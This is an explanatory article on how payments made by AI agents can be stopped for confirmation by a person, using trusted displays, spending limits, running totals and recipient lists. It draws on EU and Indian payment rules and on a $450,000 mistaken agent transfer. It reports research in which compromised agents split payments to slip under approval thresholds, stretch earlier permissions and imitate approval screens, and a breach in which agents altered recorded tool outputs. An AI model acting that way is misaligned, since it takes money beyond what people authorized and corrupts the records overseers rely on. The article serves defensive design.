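# Confirming an AI agent's payments on a trusted display: spending limits, unfamiliar recipients and the return of the decision to a person

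## Why a payment goes back to a person, and who takes part

An AI agent is software built around a language model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Some people and firms now let agents pay for things on their behalf, usually after limiting which recipients an agent may pay without asking, and how much. When a payment would exceed a limit or go to someone the agent has never paid, it stops and the decision returns to the person who authorized the agent. That person needs to see the real payment on a screen the agent cannot alter or imitate, and to answer through a channel the agent cannot use.

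### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger on the social network X about 52 million units of a cryptocurrency named after the agent. The stranger had asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $320. The operator estimated that the agent had sent roughly $450,000 worth.

The operator, Nik Pash, told the story under his online name, pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He ran the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, and had given it a wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and put five percent of the supply into the same wallet. The agent began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged in its replies. A software error later made the session impossible to load, so Pash had to start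 a new one. The new session recovered the routine from the old transcripts, but not the wallet's balance. So when the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and checked the balance only afterward, it found 52 million and treated all of them as what it had just bought.

Pash at first suspected an exploit or planted instructions, but concluded that there had been neither. The OECD incident database entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misreading of the stranger's request. Pash's explanation deserves more weight, because he had the logs and the OECD entry is a machine-written summary. The entry also values the transfer at $441,000, while the news outlet ForkLog puts it at about $250,000. This difference hardly matters here, since even the lowest figure is nearly 800 times what the stranger asked for.

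A cap on single payments, for example $1,000, would have stopped the transfer and still allowed the $500 payments the agent made to strangers later that day for small errands. A rule that sends every first payment to a new recipient back to the operator would also have stopped the transfer, but Pash would then have had to review every other gift to a new recipient as well.

The agent calculated this payment as about $300, which is well under any sensible limit. The cap would therefore have helped only if something other than the agent had calculated the amount.

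### Four parties, and a small firm

A payment of this kind involves four parties. The principal is the person or firm that delegated the authority to pay, and the decision returns to the principal when a payment stops. The agent prepares and requests payments. The payment service (a bank, card issuer, wallet or gateway) holds the money and makes the payment, and the recipient is whoever is to receive the money. Pash was the principal in the Lobstar Wilde case, and nothing in his account suggests that the wallet checked the agent's request against any rule before paying.

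Unlike the other parties to a payment, an AI agent can cause a loss but cannot be held responsible for it. PayPal, in describing the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification that Google began for payments made by agents, assigns accountability to real-world entities such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and not to the agent. If a payment goes wrong, those parties have to settle among themselves who authorized what, and they need evidence that does not depend on what the agent reports.

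Suppose a four-person firm has twelve established suppliers and a purchasing agent that makes 200 payments a month, about ten every working day. The agent now wants to pay €480 to a supplier it has never paid. This may be a good find, a misread invoice or a fraud, and the request looks much the same in each case. The firm is the principal, but one of its four people has to read the request on the screen and decide on its behalf.

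### Approving a purchase and approving conditions

Online payment developed on the assumption that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. According to AP2's introduction, an agent breaks that assumption, making it unclear how anyone can verify that the user authorized a particular purchase or that the request reflects what the user wanted.

A person can consent to an agent's payment in two ways, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls "Human Present" and "Human Not Present". In the first, the person sees the finished purchase and approves both it and its payment. In the second, the person approves constraints in advance, and the agent later assembles a purchase that fits them and signs for it with its own key. A mandate is the signed, machine-readable statement of what the agent may buy or pay.

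Direct approval and advance approval differ in how much the person knows when consenting. Someone who approves the €480 payment directly knows the supplier and the sum. Someone who approved "office supplies, up to a monthly total" three weeks earlier consented to a class of payments, most of which did not exist yet, and had no chance to notice anything odd about this one.

Conditions set in advance also have to be ones a program can test. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) separates objective rules, such as never sending money to a particular account number, from subjective ones, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes. Only objective rules leave nothing to interpret. One of the rules it implements forbids payments to merchants outside an approved list and payments above a set cap, which is close to what the firm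 needs. A rule like "Only use reputable suppliers" would be no use, because someone has to judge which suppliers are reputable, and without a person involved that would probably be the agent.

The firm combines direct approval with advance conditions because neither is enough alone. If the principal had to approve every payment directly, they would get ten requests a day, nearly all for suppliers the firm has paid many times, and would probably not read the ninth as carefully as the first. If the firm relied only on advance conditions, nobody would check a new supplier. Advance conditions therefore cover routine payments, and an escalation condition, a rule that sends a payment to the principal for a decision instead of executing it, covers the rest. Those remaining payments need direct approval because the principal has not yet consented to them.

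### From request to record

For the €480 payment the sequence runs as follows.

1. **Request.** The agent asks the payment service to pay €480 to the new supplier. It may add a reason.
2. **Check against the rules.** The payment service compares the request with the firm's limits and with its recipient list, the recipients that the agent may pay without asking. The agent has no part in the comparison.
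3. **Stop.** The supplier is not on the list, so an escalation condition applies. The payment service holds the payment, and the agent learns only that a decision is pending.
4. **Confirmation request.** The payment service puts the question to the responsible person over an out-of-band channel, a route that does not pass through anything the agent can read or write. A trusted display, the kind of screen the agent cannot touch, shows the payment as the payment service holds it.
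5. **Decision.** The person approves or refuses, and proves who they are in doing so.
6. **Execution or refusal.** After an approval the payment service executes the payment it has been holding. After a refusal, or if nobody answers in time, no money moves.
7. **Record.** The payment service keeps what it displayed, who decided and when, and what it then executed.

The sixth step is easy to get wrong. If the agent resubmits the payment after approval, the new version may differ from the one the person saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a research gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU), built as a reference design, which prevents this by keeping its own copy of the request. When ASU stops a request, the agent receives only an identifier, without the text on the approval page or any code it could pass on. The user opens that page on a phone and approves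 with a passkey, a cryptographic key on the device that signs after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The agent then returns with the identifier, and ASU executes the stored version. If the agent sends altered details along with the identifier, ASU refuses the request and executes nothing.

On a laptop, ASU took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to stop a request and 3.4 milliseconds to verify an approval, excluding time spent on the network and by the person. Most of the delay comes from waiting for someone to pick up the phone and read.

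### Where the arrangement comes from

Banks faced most of this problem before AI agents existed. In the early days of online banking, banks often gave customers a printed list of single-use codes, and the customer typed in one code for each transfer. Any code worked for any transfer, so a code meant for the rent could authorize a different payment. A later version required a particular numbered code from the list, which made a stolen code harder to use but still did not tie it to an amount or an account. The European Union banned that version in 2019.

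The better answer was transaction signing, in which the code depends on the details of the transfer. Some German and Austrian banks use a handheld reader that shows these details on its own small screen. Once the customer has checked them, the reader calculates a code that is valid for that transfer only. In 2012 the EU's network security agency advised banks to assume that every customer's computer was infected, and to let customers check the transaction somewhere other than that computer. The same caution makes sense with a payment agent even if nobody thinks it malicious, because an agent can also be mistaken, as Lobstar Wilde was about a balance.

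A separate screen helps people check only the details it shows. For a batch of transfers, the handheld readers displayed the number of transfers and the total, so customers could confirm the batch without seeing any of the recipients.

European payment law made much of this mandatory. Under strong customer authentication, a payer has to prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a PIN and a phone. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a password and a one-time code typed into the same fraudulent page amount to one factor, because whoever runs the page gets both. For remote payments, the European standards also require dynamic linking, which means that the authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

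The idea of a trusted path goes back to computer security standards of the 1980s for systems that handled sensitive data. The current glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *trusted path* as a mechanism through which a user communicates directly with a system's security functions. Only the user or those functions can activate it, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. Preventing imitation matters as much as preventing interference, because an agent that drew a perfect copy of the bank's approval screen would do as much damage as one that tampered with the real screen.

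The principle that what you see is what you sign comes from work on digital signatures, and Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase in 1998. The principle was already hard to meet with smart cards, which can sign but usually have no screen to show what they are signing. *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments* (Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang, 1999) addresses the case where nobody can trust the machine that holds the card reader, and its solution requires a separate verification server.

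In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits that the signature covers, only one possible representation of them. Payments have the same problem. The person at the firm sees a supplier's name, but the money goes to an account number, and the person relies on software to match the two correctly. The agent must not be able to control or alter that software.

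### Why a "yes" in the agent's chat is weak evidence

Many agent systems pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. The simplest form is a question in the chat window where the principal already talks to the agent, which the principal answers by typing "yes".

Suppose Pash had told Lobstar Wilde to message him on Telegram before each gift. The message would presumably have asked whether to send about $300 in tokens to a man with a sick uncle. Pash found the routine amusing and might well have agreed. The question would have been honestly mistaken, because it would have come from the same misreading of the wallet as the payment. A chat confirmation shows the principal only the agent's description of a payment, which is least reliable in the cases where a check is needed.

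It can also be unclear who approved an action, because anyone who can write in the channel can answer the agent's question. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), a two-week test of live agents. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who did not own the agent.

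Kodathala and colleagues also built a formal model of several approval designs and used a theorem prover to search it for attacks. With a compromised agent, the in-chat "yes" failed the two tests that matter most here. A payment could run that the person had not approved, and a payment could count as approved without the person's approval. The analysis shows that the design permits these failures, but it does not measure how often they happen. The study had no human participants, so it also did not measure how many people would miss a false description in a chat.

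An approval may also need to be proved later. If the firm disputes the €480 payment, a chat log kept by the agent is poor evidence, since an agent with write access could change it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 security breach in which agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Their own experiments suggest that ordinary conversation is a poor record even without tampering. Working from what existing agents record, where permissions are often embedded in natural-language exchanges, their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The figure rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded authorizations and other security-relevant facts as structured data, with slightly more false alarms (7.4% against 6.7%). The change covered more than approvals, so not all of the gain can be attributed to them.

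Hua and colleagues propose records in which the program that runs the agent directly logs each approval, who gave it, and the exact action and inputs it covers. A verifier then checks that the approval came before the action and matches it in every detail. A "yes" in a chat window, three messages below the agent's question, would not pass that check.

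## Setting spending limits

The firm has to decide in advance which of its agent's 200 monthly payments may go through without a person's review, and it can make much of this decision by setting spending limits. Limits cap the firm's losses from unreviewed payments and identify the payments that deserve a person's time. A limit that works well for one purpose can fail at the other. For instance, a low cap on single payments sends every large payment to a person but hardly restricts the total, because a mistaken agent can make many small ones.

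### Kinds of limit and the losses they bound

Suppose the firm's average payment is €80, so the agent normally spends about €16,000 a month. The firm might set the following limits, and a payment would have to meet all of them to go through without review.

| Limit | Example setting | Loss it bounds | Loss it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per payment | €1,500 to a known supplier | One badly wrong payment, such as a misplaced decimal point | The same error many times over |
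| Per period | €2,000 a day and €20,000 a month | The sum of all wrong payments before someone notices | Wrong payments that fit the budget |
| Number of payments | 25 a day | Loops and duplicate orders | A few large wrong payments |
| Category | Stationery, packaging, postage | Purchases outside the agent's job | Bad purchases inside it |
| Expiry date | End of the quarter | Losses under a permission everyone has forgotten | Anything before that date |

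With only the €1,500 per-payment cap, 200 payments could total €300,000 in a month, nearly nineteen times normal spending. The monthly limit reduces this maximum to €20,000.

The daily limit matters because problems can go unnoticed. If the agent goes wrong on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, it can spend four calendar days' allowances, or €8,000. If the €2,000 limit applied to any 24-hour period instead of each calendar day, the agent could spend at most €6,000, because it could no longer use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after.

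Limits on the number of payments help when each payment is small. An agent stuck in a loop, reordering €6 worth of printer labels, could place 333 orders before it reached the daily spending limit. A limit of 25 payments would stop it at €150.

Category limits are weaker than they look because card networks generally use a four-digit code for the merchant's main line of business. The code can show that the money went to a stationery shop, but not whether the agent bought paper or gift cards. If the agent assigns the category itself, the limit doesn't restrict it, because it can put any purchase in a permitted category.

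A permission with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. In the research gateway ASU, a user who approves a payment can tick "allow similar" to permit further payments. Kodathala and colleagues limit each such permission to a maximum number of uses, a total amount, an expiry date, one session, one tool and one recipient. Even so, one careless tick can authorize several payments. They simulated an approver who approves 30% of requests without reading them. Attempts to stretch an earlier permission succeeded 70% of the time with "allow similar", compared with 30% under a similar design without it.

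*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a person who approves a payment beyond the agent's limits approves only that payment, and the limits stay the same for the next one. The authors are executives of ChainIT, the company whose product they describe, and they report no measurements, so the paper is useful as a specification but not as evidence that the product works. The stricter rule is the safer default for the firm, because someone who approves €480 for a new supplier has thought about that purchase, but probably not about what the agent should be free to do next month.

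### The amount above which asking pays

Asking costs something even when nothing is wrong, because someone has to stop and read, the payment waits, and now and then the person refuses a payment that was fine. So the firm should ask only when the loss it can expect to prevent is larger than that cost. Five quantities determine this, besides the amount x:

- q is the chance that the payment is wrong.
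- d is the chance that the person stops a wrong payment when asked about it.
- c is the cost of the time and delay caused by one request.
- f is the chance that the person refuses a good payment.
- v is what such a refusal costs.

If nobody asks, the expected loss is q·x. If the payment service does ask, the firm always pays c. It also loses x whenever the payment is wrong and the person misses it, which costs q·(1 − d)·x on average, and it loses v whenever the person refuses a good payment, which costs (1 − q)·f·v on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

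q·x > c + q·(1 − d)·x + (1 − q)·f·v

Subtracting q·(1 − d)·x from both sides leaves

**q·d·x > c + (1 − q)·f·v**

and dividing by q·d gives the threshold, the amount above which asking pays:

x > [c + (1 − q)·f·v] / (q·d)

These figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the formula. Let d be 0.8, so the person stops four out of five wrong payments. Let c be €0.50, about one minute of work at €30 an hour. Let f·v be €0.10, for example a 1 in 100 chance of refusing a good payment at a cost of €10. Suppose that 1 payment in 2,000 is wrong when the firm already knows the recipient, and 1 in 100 when the recipient is new.

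For a known recipient, the cost of asking is €0.50 + 0.9995 × €0.10, or just under €0.60. Dividing by 0.0005 × 0.8 gives a threshold of about €1,500. For a new recipient, the cost is almost the same, but the divisor is 0.01 × 0.8, so the threshold falls to about €75.

| | Known recipient (q = 1 in 2,000) | New recipient (q = 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold if the person stops 80% of wrong payments | about €1,500 | about €75 |
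| Threshold if the person stops 40% | about €3,000 | about €150 |

The firm's €480 payment falls between the two thresholds in the top row. If it were going to one of the twelve established suppliers, asking would cost €0.60 to prevent an expected loss of about €0.19, so it would not be worthwhile. Because the supplier is new, asking prevents an expected loss of €3.84. For a payment of €480, asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of an error is above roughly 1 in 640.

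By the same arithmetic, the firm shouldn't ask about every payment. If all 200 payments went to known suppliers at the average of €80, asking about each one would cost €120 a month and prevent an expected loss of €6.40.

Halving d doubles both thresholds, because a check that catches half as many errors is worth the same minute only if twice as much money is at stake. With a less careful reader, more money therefore goes through unreviewed, and the reader also misses more errors in the payments they do review. d probably depends on the threshold too, since people tend to read less carefully when they get more requests. Lowering the threshold to catch more errors may therefore cause people to miss more of the large ones.

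The firm will also struggle to measure q. It makes 2,400 payments a year, so an error rate of 1 in 2,000 means about one wrong payment a year, and roughly three years in ten would pass without any. A year without errors doesn't rule out a rate as high as 1 in 800, which would lower the threshold from €1,500 to €600. For new suppliers, q is even harder to measure, because at two a month and an error rate of 1 in 100, the firm would see about one wrong payment every four years.

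€1,500 is therefore only a rough estimate, but the ratio between the two thresholds is easier to defend. If a payment to a new recipient is twenty times as likely to be wrong, its threshold should be about a twentieth as high, whatever the firm assumes about its staff's time. A firm that uses one threshold for all recipients will ask for confirmation either too often for familiar suppliers or too rarely for new ones.

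The cost c also depends on what the check involves. A minute is enough to compare a name and an amount with an order. If checking a new supplier takes fifteen minutes on the phone, c rises to €7.50 and the threshold to about €950, or less if the call also catches more errors.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts the whole amount of a wrong payment as lost. Some wrong payments can be recovered, for instance through a card dispute, but others almost never can, as with most cryptocurrency transfers. If the firm expects to recover half of what it pays in error by card, the threshold for a new recipient doubles to €150 for card payments and stays at €75 for irreversible ones. Blackburn and colleagues list an irreversible payment method among the reasons to return a decision to a person, along with a new recipient, a changed destination account and a higher amount.

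An average also doesn't show whether the principal could bear a particular loss. A 1 in 2,000 chance of wrongly paying out €40,000 has an expected cost of only €20, but if the firm keeps €45,000 in its account, that payment could leave it unable to pay wages. Under the formula, the agent should ask a person about such a payment, since €40,000 is far above €1,500, but the formula also assumes that the person misses one error in five. Above some amount, the firm therefore needs a stronger safeguard than asking one person. It could require a second approver, or have the payment service refuse the payment whoever approves it.

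The formula's most serious omission is that it keeps q fixed, while an opponent can adapt. A fraudster who works out that the firm reviews new suppliers only above €75 will have reason to send invoices for less. Payments just below the threshold would then be the riskiest, although the formula treats them as not worth a minute of review. Keeping the threshold secret is weak protection, because anyone who sees which payments stop and which go through can narrow it down. A sound design has to keep losses acceptable even when someone knows every limit, so it must cap the total of all payments below the threshold.

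The firm in this example sends every first payment to a person, whatever the amount, partly because a first payment often makes the recipient familiar. The €1,500 threshold then applies to later payments instead of the €75 one. If the firm goes on to pay a new supplier €480 every month, the first decision covers €5,760 in the first year. For first payments, x should therefore include the later payments likely to follow without review, which leaves few first payments small enough to skip review.

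### Why a cap on single payments needs a running total

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, separates limits that a system can check against a single transaction from limits that depend on earlier ones, such as rate limits and cumulative bounds. A payment service can apply a €1,500 per-transaction cap by checking only the current payment, but to apply a €2,000 daily limit it has to store what the agent has already spent. If that record is missing or wrong, the service can't enforce the daily limit reliably.

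Kodathala and colleagues tested what happens without the memory. In their scripted trials, a compromised agent split one large payment into pieces that were each too small to require approval. Without a limit on the total, this worked every time under every approval design they compared, including ASU's own, because the gateway never requested approval. The attack never worked when the total was limited.

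By default, ASU asks for confirmation again once a user's agent has taken more than five actions, or moved more than $200, within 600 seconds. An earlier "allow similar" permission does not satisfy that request. Every action except reading counts toward the action limit, including emails and file changes as well as payments.

The default limit of $200 every ten minutes would let an agent pay out up to $28,800 a day (144 periods × $200) to recipients the gateway already recognizes, without anyone being asked to confirm. That is far more than this firm could afford to lose, yet the same default would interrupt an ordinary €300 order to an established supplier. The firm needs a short-period limit to stop a sudden burst of payments and a daily or monthly limit to stop losses that build up slowly.

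AP2 mandates can carry a budget too, but Kodathala and colleagues found that the reference implementation counts earlier spending against it only if the integrating company records that spending and supplies the total at each check. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget will both pass even when their sum exceeds it. Whoever builds on AP2 has to keep the total somewhere the agent cannot write to.

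Some further choices decide what the total means:

- **Whose total it is.** The payment service should keep one total for the firm as a whole. If each session had its own, an agent could get a fresh allowance by opening another session.
- **Which currency.** The payment service has to convert amounts at its own rate, since the agent's figure can be as wrong as Lobstar Wilde's was.
- **Whether approved payments count.** If the daily limit exists to bound unreviewed spending, a €1,800 payment that someone has approved shouldn't use up nearly all of it and stop the day's routine orders. If it exists to protect the bank balance, every payment has to count. The firm may want one limit of each kind.
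- **What refunds do.** A refund that restores the allowance lets the agent spend the same money again, so a supplier who keeps refunding and recharging could keep the net total low while many payments go out. Counting only outgoing payments avoids this.

### Reserving budget for simultaneous payments

Even with an accurate running total, an agent can exceed its spending limit when two payments arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent €19,300 of its €20,000 monthly limit and then requests two payments of €480 at the same instant. The payment service handles them in parallel. Each check adds €480 to €19,300 and gets €19,780, which is within the limit. Both payments go out, bringing the month's total to €20,260.

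Here the overrun is only €260. With twenty simultaneous requests it would be €8,900, because all twenty checks would read the same old figure. Software agents can easily send requests in parallel, and may do so just to finish a task sooner. Blackburn and colleagues point out that ordinary company payments have the same weakness when two people release transfers at once.

Their remedy is to reserve the budget before executing a payment. The payment service checks the remaining amount and sets aside the €480 in one indivisible step, so no other request can read the total in between. The first request brings the committed amount to €19,780. The remaining €220 is too little for the second request, so it stops.

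A reservation needs rules for how it ends. If the payment goes through, the reserved amount is recorded as spent. If the person refuses, the request expires, or the recipient's bank rejects the payment, the amount becomes available again. If the payment service sends the payment onward but times out waiting for an answer, the money may or may not have moved. Blackburn and colleagues treat this as an unknown state and require a check with the payment network before anyone tries again. The reservation should stay in place until then, since releasing it early would let the agent spend money that may already be gone.

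In their sequence, the system also reserves the budget before it asks the person, and evaluates the payment again after the answer. The reservation prevents other purchases from using up the budget before the payment is approved. But it also blocks money that routine payments may need. If nobody answers the request about the €480 from Friday until Monday, €480 less is available all weekend. Confirmation requests therefore need an expiry time, which should be short when the budget is tight.

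### European exemptions for small and low-risk payments

European law sets thresholds for strong customer authentication. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lists the cases in which a payment service may omit it.

Article 16 covers remote payments of up to €30 each. The payments made since the payer last authenticated must also not exceed €100 in total or, as an alternative test, five in number. The low-value rule therefore already combines a cap on single payments with a running total, which resets when the payer authenticates rather than after a set time. An agent paying €30 at a time would have to return the decision to a person after a handful of payments, whether these took an hour or a month. ASU's allowance, by contrast, renews every ten minutes without any action by the user.

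Article 18 lets a payment service skip authentication for larger amounts if its fraud rate is low enough. The ceiling depends on that rate, and the regulation sets different rates for cards and for credit transfers:

| Highest amount without authentication | Maximum fraud rate, remote card payments | Maximum fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
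| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of the same type. A bank that loses no more than €5 in every €100,000 of remote transfers may leave out authentication for transfers up to €500, provided it also analyses each payment in real time and finds no warning signs, such as abnormal spending by the payer. The regulation, as amended up to September 2023, still contained both exemptions (European Commission, 2023).

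This follows the same logic as the threshold formula, since a lower chance of error justifies a higher amount without a check. The expected fraud on the largest exempt payment, calculated as the ceiling times its fraud rate, is 5 to 15 cents for cards and 1.5 to 2.5 cents for transfers. The corresponding figure at the firm's assumed thresholds is 75 cents. The European ceilings are much more cautious, although the comparison is rough because the official rates count only fraud, while the firm's q must also cover misread invoices and duplicate orders.

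Because of these exemptions, the firm cannot leave the decision to its bank. A €480 transfer is below €500, so a bank with a low enough fraud rate could execute it without authentication, even though the firm has never paid this supplier. The bank may also choose not to use the exemption and ask for authentication. Either way, the bank's decision does not depend on what the firm wants to let its agent do. If the firm wants every first payment to a supplier to stop for confirmation, it needs its own rule.

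### India's rules for recurring and delegated payments

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), consolidated its rules for recurring payments in April 2026. They cover cards, prepaid instruments and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's instant payment network. According to Mondaq's *RBI Notifies Digital Payments*, a customer must complete an extra authentication step to register a standing permission, and again for the first payment. Later payments of up to ₹15,000 (about $160) can go through without it. The limit is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills.

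These higher ceilings are category limits that loosen a rule instead of tightening it. They make sense if payments of this kind are less likely to be wrong, because a lower q in the formula justifies a higher threshold.

The rules also use notice instead of a confirmation request. The Indian Express' *Reserve Bank of India revises e-mandate norms* reports that the card issuer or bank must send the customer the merchant's name, the amount, the date and the reason at least 24 hours before each payment. The customer can then opt out of that payment or the whole arrangement. If the customer does nothing, the payment goes through, whereas an unanswered confirmation request stops it. Notice takes less of the customer's time, so c is lower, but d is probably lower too, because a customer who ignores the message lets a wrong payment through. This makes notice reasonable for a subscription the customer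 has already paid several times, but a poor choice for a new supplier.

A customer's general spending limit does not apply to payments under these permissions, which "shall not be subject to any other limits / controls set by the customer", according to Zee News' *RBI's latest e-mandate rules allow recurring payments up to Rs 15000*. A customer who has capped a card at ₹10,000 a month could still be charged ₹12,000 for a subscription. The protection has to be in the permission itself, which must carry a validity period and, if the amount varies, must let the customer set a maximum. An agent that can sign up for subscriptions therefore needs a limit on the whole commitment. A service at €40 a month for two years costs €960, but a payment service that checks only the first €40 will not ask the customer about the total.

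Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) describes draft rules that the RBI published in November 2026. They include transaction limits set by the customer, a "Stop Switch" that blocks outgoing debits, and authentication of high-value transfers by a trusted person. The trusted person resembles the second approver that a small firm needs for losses it could not survive.

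UPI Circle comes closer to an agent's situation, because someone other than the account holder starts the payment. *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024), from the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, describes two forms of delegation. Under full delegation, the second user starts and completes payments alone, up to ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month. Under partial delegation, the second user can only request a payment, which the account holder completes with a PIN. UPI's ordinary limits apply to these payments because a person decides every time. An account holder can delegate to up to five people, so full delegation exposes at most ₹75,000 a month.

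In October 2025 the corporation opened the scheme to devices and software. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025) describes this as a foundation for payments by AI agents. The corporation kept the same limits on amounts and added two restrictions. Devices and software may pay only merchants within India, which would have ruled out Lobstar Wilde's gifts to strangers. They may also spend no more than ₹5,000 in total during the first 24 hours of a new delegation, which limits the damage from a wrong or fraudulent setup while the account holder has a day to notice it.

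These limits suit a household better than a business. Spread over the example firm's 200 payments, ₹15,000 a month is ₹75 each, less than €1. The time limit is looser. A full delegation in the BHIM payment app can last up to five years, according to Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity*, so one decision can authorise up to ₹900,000 in total.

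*UPI Circle (Full Delegation) APIs*, from the banking software company Oracle, describes how a bank's systems apply the limits. The second user's payment provider first checks the amount against the cap on single payments and the month's running total. The account holder's provider then checks whether the delegation is still active and validates the limits again. If the delegation is not active, the payment can still go ahead, but the provider must first ask the account holder to authorize it, as under partial delegation.

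UPI's protocol for AI agents has not yet launched. Kawale (2026), in *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards*, reported in September that NPCI had postponed it while awaiting regulatory clearance, with questions of user protection and liability still open. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, relays a Reuters report that the protocol would build on UPI Circle and on Reserve Pay, which lets a customer block a sum in their bank account for several later debits. Banks currently limit such a block to about $105 for up to 90 days. The block acts as a budget reservation backed by real money, so the agent can spend up to the reserved amount and simultaneous requests cannot exceed it.

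Bar and Bench's *UPI on Internet of Things* points out that the account holder remains liable for delegated payments under UPI Circle. The monthly cap is therefore also the amount the account holder agrees to risk on mistakes by another user or a program.

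## Deciding which recipients are familiar

The firm requires a person to confirm the first payment to each recipient and lets later ones of up to €1,500 through, so the payment service has to identify new recipients reliably. Somebody loses a minute if it treats a known supplier as new, but if it treats a new recipient as known, the €480 goes out without anyone checking the payment.

A supplier's name is not enough to show that a recipient is familiar. When the EU introduced name checks for bank transfers, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) noted that only the account identifier determined whether a transfer had gone to the right place, and that banks did not then have to verify the name. An agent that requests a payment to one of the twelve established suppliers but gives a stranger's account number is in effect asking to pay the stranger.

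For the rule that stops payments, a recipient is familiar if all of the following hold:

- The destination matches an identifier on the firm's recipient list, character for character. For a bank transfer this is the account number (IBAN), for a card payment the merchant identifier, and for a cryptocurrency payment the full blockchain address and the network.
- The principal has confirmed that entry.
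- The entry has not lapsed.
- The payment is within any cap set for that entry.

The payment service should ignore differences that don't affect the destination, such as spaces in an IBAN. For suppliers already on the list, the agent can refer to the supplier's entry and let the payment service fill in the account number, so the agent never has to copy it.

### Look-alike blockchain addresses

On blockchains, it is dangerous to treat every address in the transaction history as familiar. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes address poisoning, a fraud that exploits wallets which show only the beginning and end of an address. The fraudster gets an address that looks like a real counterparty's into the victim's history, and the victim later copies the wrong one. Some of these entries record transfers of zero, so an address can appear in the history without any money having moved.

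An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix, so a wallet that shows only the first four and last four hides 32 of them. An agent that looks up a supplier in the transaction history could, like a person, mistake a similar-looking address for the supplier's, especially if its tools return shortened addresses.

The payment service therefore has to compare the whole address, which software does more reliably than people. It must also never treat an address as familiar because of an incoming transaction.

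### Who may add a recipient

European law already has a model for such a list. Article 13 of the European Commission's regulation on strong customer authentication lets a bank skip authentication if the payee is on a list of "trusted beneficiaries" that the payer created earlier. The bank must authenticate the payer whenever the payer creates or changes the list.

Article 13 sets no expiry date and no maximum amount, so it treats a €48,000 payment to a trusted beneficiary the same as a €48 one, although the bank still has to monitor payments for fraud. The exemption for recurring payments in Article 14 is narrower and covers only a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. The firm should copy the rule for changing the list and set its own limits on what each entry permits.

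According to *Q&A 2018_4076* from the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, payers cannot change the list through a payment initiation service, a company that starts transfers from a customer's account on the customer's behalf. If such a company can write to a list, the list does not qualify for the exemption. An agent has a similar role, so it should have no write access either. Otherwise it could avoid the rule for first payments by adding the new supplier to the list before paying it.

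According to an unofficial European Commission opinion in the European Banking Authority's *Q&A 2018_4128*, other payment companies are not allowed even to suggest entries for the list, although the bank may make it easy for customers to add recipients themselves. For the firm, this means the payment service, not the agent, should offer to add a supplier, using the account number in the service's own stored copy of the payment. Letting the agent read the list does less harm, because the agent could work out most of it anyway from which payments are stopped. Reading the list also helps the agent choose a supplier whose payment won't be delayed.

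### Why a new entry needs its own confirmation

Adding the supplier to the list is a much bigger decision than approving one payment of €480. Unless the entry has its own cap, only the firm's general limits apply, and the supplier could receive up to €20,000 a month, more than forty times the amount the person looked at.

Hungary's central bank raised this problem with the European Banking Authority after finding fraud in which a very small first payment and a ticked checkbox made the recipient trusted, so later payments needed no authentication. The authority's *Q&A 2023_6827* allows a bank to reuse one of the payer's two authentication factors, but not both, when adding a recipient to the trusted list in the same session. To make the recipient trusted, the payer therefore has to do something more than approve the payment.

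The European Banking Authority's *Q&A 2018_4338* confirms that a bank may also offer to add the payee to the list before every first payment, provided that it applies strong customer authentication. The bank that asked the question pointed out that the rules link the authentication for a payment to its payee and amount, but do not link the authentication for a list change to the payee being added. It suggested that banks could add this link themselves. The firm needs this link too, because otherwise a person could confirm one supplier while the payment service adds another.

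A recipient can join the list in three ways:

| How it joins | Where it fits | What needs care |
|---|---|---|
| The principal adds it directly | The twelve established suppliers, when the firm sets up the agent | Importing old payments wholesale would also import old mistakes |
| The principal adds it after a first confirmed payment | A new supplier the firm expects to use again | The person should know whether the goods arrived |
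| A directory supplies the details | Large groups with many branches or brands | A directory can identify a recipient, but can't decide whether the firm wants to pay it |

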